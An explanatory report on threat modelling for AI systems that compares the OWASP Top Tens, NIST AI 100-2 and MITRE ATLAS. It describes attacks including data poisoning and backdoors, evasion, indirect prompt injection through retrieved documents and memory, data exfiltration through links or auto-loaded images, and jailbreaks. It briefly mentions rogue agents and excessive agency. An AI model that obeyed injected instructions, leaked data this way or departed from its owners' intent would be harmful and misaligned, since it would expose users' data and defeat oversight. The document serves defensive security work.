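# Threat modelling for AI systems: what standard threat catalogues cover, what they miss, and how to fill the gaps

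## Threats, vulnerabilities and threat models: the basic terms

Threat modelling means working out what an attacker could do to a particular system and deciding how to respond. Microsoft employees did much of the early work between about 1999 and 2012, for ordinary software. Teams that build AI systems now face the same task for products that contain a trained model, such as a fraud detector or a chatbot that answers questions from company documents.

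Such a team can start from published lists of attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, ranks the main risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks into classes, and the research organisation MITRE collects documented cases in a database called ATLAS. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act also names a few attacks. These lists are still changing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, cites an August 2026 release of ATLAS and version 0.7.0 of a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) proposes another scheme for prompt injection alone. Earlier schemes sort these attacks by injection method and impact, or by the parts of the injected text. Because the lists are unfinished, the team also needs a vocabulary for reasoning about its own system.

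### Asset, vulnerability, threat, attack, risk, control

Suppose a company filters its email with a model that has learnt from old messages to tell fraud from ordinary mail. An asset is anything of value that an attack could harm, which here is mainly the company's money. A vulnerability is a property of a system that an attacker can exploit. The filter has one because its score depends on the words in a message, so a fraudster can improve the score by adding harmless words. A threat is a potential event in which an actor exploits a vulnerability and harms an asset. For example, a fraudster could pad a fake invoice with harmless words so that the filter lets it through and a clerk pays it. An attack is an actual attempt to carry out a threat, such as sending the company a padded invoice. An attack may fail, for instance if the clerk notices the fake, and a threat exists even if nobody ever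 attempts it.

Risk combines how bad the event would be with how likely it is. A control is any measure that lowers the risk. The company could retrain the filter on padded messages, which reduces the vulnerability. It could also have a second employee confirm every new payee by phone. The filter would still be as easy to fool, but fooling it would be much less profitable.

Some sources define these terms differently, and some of the differences matter for AI. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines a vulnerability as a software or hardware flaw. That fits a programming error but fits the spam filter poorly, because the filter can weigh words exactly as it learnt to with no error in its code. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, gives a wider definition in *Vulnerability*.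 It covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, including those caused by design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. An AI team needs this wider definition. It also needs a wide definition of an asset, which Foundjem and colleagues restrict to resources that an organisation owns. A manipulated model that misreads a patient's scan harms her even though she owns no part of the system.

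"Threat" is defined even more loosely. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* collects some twenty definitions from its own publications. Most begin with "any circumstance or event" that could do harm, which includes accidents. One equates a threat with the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which is only one of the two parts of *risk* in NIST's entry for that term. It is useful to keep an actor in the definition because an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger a flaw. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues point out in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, that engineers might dismiss such a flaw if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at random.

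When a threat involves an actor, its likelihood depends on the actor's motive as well as on technique. *AI Security Overview*, a continuously updated guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, compares a spammer with a patient who photographs his skin for an automated diagnosis. The spammer profits from a wrong answer. The patient normally does not, unless he is faking a rash to claim compensation from a restaurant. The risk therefore differs between an honest patient and a fraudulent one, even though the diagnostic model is the same.

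### The four questions

A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, who might attack it and how, and what its builders will do about it. NIST describes threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. In 2016, it released a draft guide to one version of the method as an alternative to relying solely on conventional "best practice" recommendations. An AI team that relies solely on a published list of threats is in roughly the same position as organisations that rely on those recommendations.

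Many practitioners organise threat modelling around four questions, which the security engineer Adam Shostack worked out between 2006 and 2014. He is particular about their wording, which he explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024).

The question "What are we working on?" is meant to produce a shared picture of the system, in whatever form suits the team. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead the team to re-examine everything it has ever made, including parts that are now hard to change. With the narrower scope, a team that studies only its own part can miss threats that appear when separate parts are combined. Shostack concedes this, but he thinks that as the view of a system widens, a smaller share of the findings can be acted on. Hernan and colleagues seem more worried, because in their experience threats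 frequently appear only when engineers combine systems and so break assumptions that each system relied on. Their worry matters a good deal for AI products, since testing a model in isolation establishes little about the document search, tools and permissions that a product adds to it.

Shostack deliberately leaves the word "threat" out of the question "What can go wrong?" so that people who do not know the jargon can answer it and teams do not argue about definitions. Published lists of attacks are one way to remind people of possible answers.

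A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, eliminating it, transferring it to someone else or accepting it. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents that nobody looks at again; the sensible response is to stop collecting the pictures. The risk that remains after the chosen measures are in place is the residual risk.

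"Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats, filed them as bugs and fixed the bugs. Shostack later widened it to include whether the work was effective and worth the effort. In 2020 a group of practitioners published the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which, according to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, takes the four questions as its foundation. In the Manifesto, the question is whether the team did a good *enough* job. Shostack thinks this wording is useful for beginners but objects that "good enough" is hard to define. Hernan and colleagues had already admitted in 2006 that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model.

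The term "threat modelling" has two senses, which can confuse readers of AI research. Shostack distinguishes "creator" threat modelling, which helps people anticipate and prevent attacks on what they make, from "analyst" threat modelling, which helps a reader judge whether an attack is relevant. Machine-learning papers mostly use the term in roughly the analyst sense, to mean an assumption about the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's internals; in a black-box setting, the attacker can only send queries and observe the answers; a grey-box setting lies somewhere between. A "black-box threat model" therefore describes what the assumed attacker can see, but doesn't identify what to defend.

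### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Threat modellers usually draw a data-flow diagram for the first question. It has four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), data flows (data moving between them) and interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges). They also draw dotted lines, called trust boundaries, between parts that the team trusts and parts that it does not.

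Hernan and colleagues work through the example of a fictional company, Fabrikam, whose server collects accounting files from the sales force's laptops and produces weekly reports. Their first diagram contains an easy mistake. It shows data flowing into the analysis database but nobody reading it, because the customer never mentioned readers. Someone will read the data, and that person may be an attacker or a victim, so the reader belongs in the diagram. They also redraw the laptops as outside parties, because an attacker can ignore the company's software and send the server anything.

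Once the diagram is done, the team checks each element for six types of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the examples come from the Fabrikam case.

| Category | Meaning | Property it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A rival company poses as Fabrikam's server and collects the sales files |
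| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity | Someone adds a false machine to the list of sales systems |
| Repudiation | Denying an action one took | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites earlier figures and denies it |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | A competitor reads the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability | An attacker blocks the server on the last day of the quarter |
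| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Authorisation | An attacker makes the collection program run his own code |

Which categories apply depends on the type of component. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, interactors are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes are open to all six categories. Checking each component against its categories makes the search systematic, though not complete, so the results depend less on what participants happen to remember. Hernan and colleagues write that a team that deals with every threat to every component can argue that the system is secure but cannot prove it, since safe components may still combine into an unsafe whole.

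STRIDE predates today's AI products, but engineers have adapted it to them. It also combines well with published threat lists. NIST's *Genomic Data Threat Modeling* (2025), a draft guide for organisations that handle genetic data, applies STRIDE to components and data flows, then maps the findings to known taxonomies.

### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on each

OWASP AI Exchange warns that security reviews go wrong when people treat "the AI" as a single component. A machine-learning system is a chain of parts, and different attacks apply to different parts.

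The chain begins with data collection, where the developer gathers or buys the examples the model will learn from. Data poisoning means manipulating training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or may plant a backdoor, a hidden response that occurs only when an input contains a particular trigger, which the attacker must supply later. A lender whose model relies on public credit scores is exposed to poisoning because it does not control that data.

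The next step is training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its outputs fit the data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Many teams start with fine-tuning, using a model that somebody else trained. Researchers use "model poisoning" to mean tampering with a model's parameters or with updates to them, while the AI Act uses it to mean manipulating pre-trained components used in training. In either sense, an attacker can corrupt a team's model without touching the team's own data.

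A trained model's weights are a file on a server. An intruder can alter the file, which OWASP AI Exchange calls runtime model poisoning, or copy it. A stolen copy is valuable in itself and useful for further attacks, because the thief can test them on the copy without the owner seeing any suspicious queries.

Inference is the running of the model on new inputs. The attacks here often need no break-in, only the access of an ordinary user:

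- Evasion is crafting an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The padded invoice is a case of it, and researchers call such an input an adversarial example.
- In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries, records the answers and trains a substitute that imitates the original.
- Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, for instance when the attacker feeds in a person's details and studies how the model responds. It does harm only where membership is itself sensitive. If the training set consists of criminals' histories, membership marks a person as a convicted or alleged criminal.
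- Direct prompt injection applies to language models, which produce text in response to text. The attacker types instructions that make the model depart from its intended use.

OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker crafts data, from prompt injection, in which the attacker crafts instructions. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a language model receives both as text and may follow text as an instruction when the engineers meant it as content.

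This matters most when a system fetches text by itself. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in such a document or web page and never has to use the system. A sentence in a support ticket or on a public wiki is enough if the search later retrieves it, and the user is unlikely to notice because she sees only her own question. *SoK* cites an ATLAS case from August 2024 in which the security firm PromptArmor used this method to extract data from the workplace assistant Slack AI.

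Some systems also have a memory, a store of notes and plans that persists between sessions. An injected instruction that reaches the memory can steer later sessions, or other AI agents that use the same store.

Tools are functions that the model can trigger, such as sending an email, changing a database or, in one of OWASP AI Exchange's examples, closing a watertight door on a ship. They mainly increase the harm that the attacks above can do. To steal data through a system with tools, an attacker needs his own text in the model's input, a model with access to sensitive data, and a channel for sending that data out. OWASP AI Exchange, citing work by the programmer Simon Willison, calls this combination the lethal trifecta. It advises teams to assume that some injections will succeed despite any filters. A team can still cut off the model's access to the sensitive data or to the channel.

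The people who act on the outputs come last in the chain, such as the clerk who pays, the officer who approves a loan or the employee who clicks a link. A manipulated model can produce a link that contains confidential data in its address and points to the attacker's server, so that clicking it sends the data to the attacker. A diagram that stops at the model's output leaves these people out, which is the same mistake as showing a database without a reader in the Fabrikam example.

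### Unsettled names

These definitions are still unsettled, which is what people mean when they call the taxonomy of AI attacks immature. Publishers rename, split and merge categories. OWASP's list for language-model applications had an entry for training data poisoning, which became data and model poisoning in the 2025 edition. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) groups all attacks that extract or infer information about training data into a new class, so membership inference is no longer separate. Publishers also draw the boundaries between categories differently. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules, and OWASP's 2025 list describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) reports. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the two separately, while *Securing AI Systems* observes that the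 names often refer to the same attack and keeps only "prompt injection". Sometimes one term covers quite different attacks. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), "data poisoning" is a family of jailbreak prompts, which a user types into a finished model. Two suppliers can therefore both truthfully report that they tested for data poisoning when only one of them examined its training data.

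## Ranked lists: the OWASP Top Tens

A threat catalogue is any published list of threats or attacks meant for reuse across systems. The shortest kind is the ranked list, which contains a fixed number of risks in order. OWASP became known for its Top 10 of web application risks and now has three such lists for AI. One covers machine learning in general, another covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), and the newest covers agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a series of steps by itself.

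### What a top ten is for

A top ten draws attention to risks that people would otherwise overlook. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese IT forum, Eric (2026) describes testing this on himself. Before opening the 2026 LLM list, he wrote down the three risks he thought most important: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information. They matched four of the ten entries. He had not thought of attackers tampering with a third-party model or with training data, which can happen months before a user sends a request, because he had pictured only what happens once the request is sent.

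A top ten is a weaker guide to what to look at first, because OWASP ranks risks across all LLM applications, while a team has to secure one of them. A public chatbot with no confidential data and no tools has little to leak, but its owner pays for every answer it generates. Its worst problem may be a flood of expensive questions, a risk OWASP ranks sixth. A diagram in the 2026 guide is more useful for setting priorities. As Eric describes it, OWASP arranges the ten risks in rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. He concludes that there is no standard answer to which risk to fix first. A team should decide which impact would harm it most and work outwards from there.

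An unsigned reference page, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, points out that the list's entries describe risks and do not set a baseline of controls, so an organisation cannot derive a test plan directly from them. The cutoff at ten is also a convention, so readers will not see the risk in eleventh place, even though it may be almost as serious as the one in tenth.

### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

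OWASP's list for machine learning in general dates from 2023. OWASP addresses it to developers, machine-learning engineers and application security experts, and includes poor security habits in engineering work as well as deliberate attacks. Its ten entries are:

1. Input manipulation, an umbrella term that includes evasion
2. Data poisoning
3. Model inversion, which means reconstructing training data from a model's behaviour, for example personal information from a face recognition model
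4. Membership inference
5. Model theft
6. AI supply chain attacks, which reach the system through components that others supply
7. Transfer learning attacks, which exploit the reuse of a model trained for one task in another
8. Model skewing, which shifts the data a model learns from so that its answers drift in the attacker's favour
9. Output integrity attacks, which change a result on its way from the model to the user
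10. Model poisoning, in the sense of tampering with the model's parameters

The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top Ten is the only one of the three lists written for systems such as the email filter that scores messages for fraud. The padded invoice that slips past the filter falls under input manipulation. The list covers fewer kinds of attack than its length suggests, because data poisoning, transfer learning attacks, model skewing and model poisoning all corrupt what the model has learnt. It has no entry named prompt injection.

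It is also an unfinished draft, version 0.3, with a copyright notice that ends in 2023, and its ratings are unpolished. OWASP gives input manipulation 5 for exploitability, labelled "easy", and 5 for impact, labelled "difficult", on the grounds that the attack requires knowledge of deep learning. Difficulty is not a kind of impact, and the "difficult" label contradicts the "easy" one. OWASP notes below the chart that the figures are only a sample and that the real assessment depends on each system's circumstances.

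The draft carries a notice that contributors are modifying it frequently, but that no longer seems true. The reference page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* calls the draft dormant and considers coverage of traditional machine learning thin as a result. The page is unsigned, which makes it weak evidence, but OWASP's recent work also suggests the draft is inactive. An appendix to the 2026 LLM guide maps the guide's entries to nine other frameworks, three of them from OWASP, but not to the machine learning list. A team with a fraud filter can still use the draft as a reminder, but should not expect it to reflect attacks discovered since 2023.

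### The LLM Top 10 and its 2026 edition

The list for LLM applications has had more attention. DeepStrike, a security-testing company, dates its first version to August 2023, a revision to October 2023 and the 2025 edition to November 2024. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026 on the guide's download page, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August. On 12 August, Eric found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, so anyone who cites the list should name the edition.

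OWASP kept the same ten entries in 2026 but renamed one, widened several and changed the rank of eight. The table follows the comparison in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, which sells application security software.

| 2026 rank | Entry in 2026 | 2025 rank | What changed in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Adds instructions hidden in images or audio, instructions that persist in memory, and the wider damage possible with agents |
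| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | No change reported |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Refers readers to the agentic list where the model acts by itself |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Includes misplaced trust in model files and similar artefacts |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Absorbs the subversion of fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Shifts from denial of service to the cost an attacker can impose |
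| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Extends from users who trust false answers to false answers that trigger actions |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Was System Prompt Leakage; now covers everything the model sees and the user does not |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | None |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Adds output that command-line windows interpret, and programs that automatically load web addresses from an answer |

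Excessive agency means a system has more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. For example, an assistant that only needs to read a calendar may also be able to delete it.

Unbounded consumption attacks run up the model owner's computing bill. Some models generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a model with tools can turn one question into a chain of operations, so a question that costs the attacker almost nothing can be expensive for the owner. Limiting the number of requests therefore offers little protection. Invicti reports that OWASP recommends caps on spending and on the amount of text processed.

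A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The model also receives other text that the user doesn't see, and an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP lists developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information. Under the old name, a team might have protected the system prompt and left a password in a tool description. Under the new entry, developers should assume that attackers can discover all of this text, keep secrets out of it and never rely on it as the only check on what a user may do. The severity of a leak depends on what an attacker can do next. Leaking a tone-of-voice instruction is trivial, but a tool description may show the attacker exactly which function to target.

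Vector and embedding weaknesses concern document search. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, which lets software find passages with similar meanings. If several customers share one database of embeddings, one customer could infer information about another's documents, even if every customer has to log in.

Improper output handling occurs when an application passes a model's output to another program without checking it. A browser, for example, may run part of an answer as code. Some programs also load any image whose address appears in an answer, so an attacker who gets confidential data into that address can receive it without the user clicking a link.

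Ranks are relative, so a change of rank doesn't show whether a risk has grown or shrunk. Improper Output Handling fell five places, yet its scope increased. Invicti wrongly calls Excessive Agency's rise from sixth to third the biggest on the list. Unbounded Consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports this four-place rise and attributes it to practitioners now giving more weight to the exhaustion of resources and money.

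Because the list has a fixed length, OWASP can add a new attack only by dropping an entry or broadening one, and in 2026 it only broadened entries. Broadening an entry improves coverage, the share of relevant threats that a catalogue names specifically enough to act on, less than it appears to. "Prompt Injection" now includes instructions hidden in photographs, but a developer who reads only the ten names will not learn that photographs are a problem. That detail is in the text of the entry, which summaries of the list usually leave out.

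### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

Every earlier edition of the LLM list relied entirely on the judgement of practitioners, hundreds of whom voted on which risks mattered most. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared their votes with a record of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the result.

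The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to process the records. About 86 per cent of the records (6,639) contained enough detail to classify. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* cites all 7,714 as the evidence behind the ranking, but the 1,075 records without enough detail could not have supported any particular entry. If some kinds of incident tend to be poorly described, leaving these records out would also make those kinds look rarer than they are.

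The vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the incident record for one-quarter. According to Help Net Security, the project leads chose this split because they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of people who do the work. An invented calculation shows how such a split behaves. Suppose that each risk has a vote score V and an incident score I, both between 0 and 1, and that its combined score is

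0.75 × V + 0.25 × I.

A risk with a vote score of 0.9 and an incident score of 0.1 gets 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A risk with a vote score of 0.3 and an incident score of 0.9 gets 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.45, so it ranks well below the first despite having nine times the incident score. A risk with a lower vote score can rank higher only if its lead in incident score is more than three times its deficit in vote score. The deficit here is 0.6, so the lead would have to exceed 1.8, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1.

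The incident record can still change the order of risks with similar vote scores. A third risk with a vote score of 0.4 and an incident score of 0.2 would get 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. It would rank below the risk with a vote score of 0.3, despite its higher vote score.

It is unclear whether OWASP publishes its full formula. The OWASP download page doesn't give one, and Invicti and Help Net Security report only the two weights. A full formula would have to specify how to convert votes and incident counts into comparable numbers, and whether severe incidents count for more than minor ones.

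The choice of method can change the top two places. The simplest method would be to average each risk's position in the vote with its position in the incident record, using the same weights. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Invicti reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, which makes it eleventh at best. Its average position would then be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti also reports that the vote and the incident record fully agree on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If both put it second, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place. Since OWASP put prompt injection first, it probably did not average positions. Either it used scores in which prompt injection had a very large lead among voters, or the project leads adjusted the outcome by judgement. Both approaches would be defensible, but readers cannot tell which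 one OWASP used.

The missing scores also make it hard to check claims about where voters and incidents agree. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in the press release by OWASP (2026) that they agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. Invicti repeats this, but in the same article names Sensitive Information Disclosure as the only entry with full agreement. Zenity supports the project and welcomes the attention to agents, so its reading of the result is not neutral.

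### Why voters and incidents disagree

The practitioner vote and the incident record differ most on two risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on the incident record alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it came near the top in the incident record, which raised it from ninth place to seventh.

The project leads attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". They argue that teams work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach public databases. The low count would then reflect spending on defence and be a poor measure of the danger. The basic argument is sound, since a bank that spends heavily on vaults may suffer few break-ins and still need the vaults.

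The count would also be low if attacks were simply rare. To separate the two explanations, OWASP would need figures for blocked attempts, or evidence that poorly defended products suffer many more successful injections than well-defended ones. The accounts of the guide by Help Net Security and Invicti contain neither, and some of their details fit the defence explanation badly. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route, so defences cannot be keeping the count down there. The guide also opens by advising teams to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. This advice would be much less urgent if defences routinely stopped prompt injection. The project leads could answer that good design limits the harm after a successful injection, and that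 harmless injections do not become public incidents. That is plausible, but it is different from claiming that teams block the attacks.

A rival explanation is that vulnerability databases record defects in code better than they record model behaviour. An entry normally identifies a product, the affected versions and a flaw that the supplier can fix. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes a company's assistant reveal a customer's file, the assistant's code may contain no error, and the company may reword its system prompt and tell nobody. The incident then never enters the database, however weak the defences were.

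Misinformation seems to count against this rival explanation, because a false answer is purely model behaviour and misinformation ranks near the top of the incident record. But OWASP also drew on a database of AI harms, which would probably include cases such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. Prompt injection could go unrecorded in both sources, since it may involve no code defect for one to record and no visible victim for the other. A breakdown of the 6,639 incidents by source would help to test this. If the misinformation cases came almost entirely from the harm database, the difference between the two risks would partly reflect OWASP's choice of sources.

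How the classifiers label an incident may matter too. Prompt injection is a method of attack, and information disclosure is one possible result. When an injected instruction causes a leak, the public record may mention only the leak, so the incident counts towards Sensitive Information Disclosure. It could count towards both categories if OWASP allowed multiple labels, but the published accounts do not mention whether it did.

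Another, more basic reason to expect many cases of misinformation is that it doesn't require an attacker. A model can give a false answer to any ordinary question, while prompt injection happens only when somebody attempts it. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a serious vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Most of the other entries describe something an attacker exploits, so comparing their incident counts with those for misinformation means comparing attacks with accidents, which have far more opportunities to happen.

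The defence effect is therefore a hypothesis, and the gaps in the record explain the low count at least as well. Either way, the count is a poor measure of the danger, so it gives a team no reason to neglect prompt injection. A team can judge the danger better by asking whether outsiders can get text into its model's input and what the model could then do.

The high count for misinformation matters because, as the project leads note, software increasingly acts on a model's output without a person reading it first. For a threat model, the team has to add an actor by asking who would gain from a false output and whether that person could cause it, for instance by planting a document with a false bank account number where the assistant will find it.

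### When the model acts: the Agentic Top 10

According to CyberSaint, OWASP published the first edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, although the edition is dated 2026. CyberSaint names five of the risks it contains:

- goal hijacking, in which an attacker replaces the agent's objective with one of his own
- tool misuse
- privilege abuse
- memory poisoning
- rogue agents, which depart from what their owners intended

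In the 2026 LLM guide, the project leads explicitly separate the two lists. The LLM list covers a model as a component inside an application. The agentic list covers a model once it becomes an actor (here, the model itself, not an attacker). Help Net Security quotes their signs that a model is an actor: it can call tools, carries memory between sessions, and triggers consequences elsewhere.

In a program that summarises a page of text and shows the summary to the person who asked for it, the model is a component. An assistant that reads incoming email, remembers earlier requests and issues refunds is an actor. An assistant that only drafts refunds for an employee to approve is harder to classify. The model has a memory and starts the refund, but a person makes the final decision. If the employee approves two hundred drafts a day without reading them, the approval changes very little. Whether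 the same software is a component or an actor could therefore depend on how carefully employees review its drafts.

The threats do not divide neatly between the two lists either. Excessive Agency is on the LLM list even though it is mainly about tools and permissions, and the 2026 version of Prompt Injection includes instructions that persist in memory. Conversely, a question-and-answer program whose model calls no tools can still send data to an attacker if it automatically loads a web address from the model's answer. The boundary is therefore more useful as a reminder to check the other list than as a reason to ignore it.

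The project leads seem to agree. Invicti reports that they call the lists complementary and say neither covers the full picture alone. Invicti advises teams to use both whenever a product's design is at all close to agentic. That is sensible, but the lists overlap, so together they contain fewer than twenty separate threats. An instruction in an email that makes the refund assistant pay the wrong person could count as prompt injection and excessive agency on one list and as goal hijacking and tool misuse on the other. The team would then have four entries for one attack, and still none for a customer who has worked out that the assistant never asks for a receipt when the refund is under fifty euros.

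## Taxonomies and knowledge bases: NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP ranks risks by importance, but NIST and MITRE do not. NIST publishes a taxonomy that sorts attacks into classes by stated criteria, and MITRE publishes a knowledge base of attacker behaviour from documented cases.

| Kind of catalogue | Example | How an entry gets in | How the publisher arranges entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | OWASP Top Tens | Practitioners judge the risk important; the 2026 LLM list also uses incident counts | By rank |
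| Taxonomy | NIST AI 100-2 | Researchers have studied the attack and it still works | By properties of the attack |
| Knowledge base | MITRE ATLAS | Somebody has carried out the attack, at least in a research setting | By what the attacker is trying to achieve |

### How NIST sorts attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current final edition of NIST AI 100-2, sort attacks by five criteria:

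- the type of system: predictive AI assigns a label or a number, as the fraud filter does, while generative AI produces new text or images
- the stage of learning at which the attack happens, mainly training or deployment
- the attacker's goal, meaning the property of the system that he wants to violate
- the attacker's capabilities, meaning what he can control or reach
- the attacker's knowledge of the system, from white-box to black-box

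NIST lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the source code, control of the inputs the model receives once deployed, query access to the model, and a "label limit", which is a restriction that stops the attacker from choosing the labels on the training data. A fraudster who emails the company controls some of the filter's inputs. If the company later retrains the filter on the mail it has received, he also controls some of the training data. But the company's clerks decide which messages to label as fraud, so the label limit applies to him. NIST calls poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning.

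A team can combine the criteria to rule attacks out. Planting a backdoor by poisoning requires control of both the training data and later inputs, since the attacker must teach the model the trigger and then supply it. If the company trains its filter only on example messages that its own staff wrote, an outside fraudster can't poison the data. The team still has to consider backdoors, because someone who controls the source code, such as a contractor who does the training, can also plant one.

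The table below condenses the index of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues.

| Heading in the index | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: users cannot get timely, reliable service | Data, clean-label and model poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity: the system produces what the attacker wants | Evasion; targeted, backdoor, clean-label and model poisoning | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
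| Privacy: restricted information leaks | Model extraction; reconstruction of training data; membership and property inference | Extraction of data or prompts; membership inference; training data attacks; backdoor poisoning; leaks from user interactions; compromise of connected resources; direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Misuse: someone gets past the developer's restrictions on harmful uses | No class | Prompt injection |
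| Supply chain | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make the model do far more computation than usual. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for a few chosen inputs. Property inference reveals something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of customers who defaulted on a loan.

The first four headings are goals, but the supply chain is a route of attack. A tampered model from a supplier can therefore fall under both "supply chain" and "integrity". *Securing AI Systems* criticises this kind of overlap, pointing out that model poisoning has three identification numbers and that "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attacks from different angles. Some repetition is reasonable, since one method can serve several goals and a defender needs to know them all. The numbering is harder to justify, because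 prompt injection keeps one number under four headings while model poisoning gets a new number under each of three. NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report lists an error on the page where the index begins, so anyone who copies numbers into a contract should check them against the planned corrections.

NIST AI 100-2 excludes accidental failures and leaves conventional attacks on the computers that run a model to other taxonomies. It also does not claim to be exhaustive on adversarial machine learning, a subject on which it reports more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

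NIST released a draft successor to AI 100-2, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index of these attacks, whereas the 2025 edition has less than a page on agent security. The sorting criteria look the same. NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", so a search for the old term could miss the new edition.

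### How ATLAS records attacks

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The project's introductory note, *ATLAS*, explains that MITRE wanted to present threats to AI in a form that security researchers already know. ATT&CK suited this aim, since 81 per cent of the 325 large and medium-sized enterprises in a 2020 survey across the UK, the US and Australia used it.

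ATLAS and ATT&CK both organise attacks into tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. A tactic is the attacker's aim at some point in an attack, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. A technique is a method of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific method. ATLAS also contains case studies, which break an incident or demonstration down into techniques, and mitigations, which are measures against particular techniques. When MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics came directly from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021).

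The standard of evidence is lower than in ATT&CK. MITRE (2024) describes ATT&CK as resting on real-world observations, while ATLAS also accepts realistic demonstrations by security teams, and its introductory note adds academic research. A reader of an early edition could easily have mistaken a laboratory result for a crime. In September 2025, MITRE addressed this by giving each technique a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as follows:

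- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Some catalogues require even less evidence. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* (2026) describes an open framework by Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian. The framework lists plausible techniques that nobody has yet observed in a real attack, and gives the highest priority to those with working demonstration code. An ATLAS technique at the Feasible level could also fit that description, so there is no sharp boundary between recording attacks and anticipating them.

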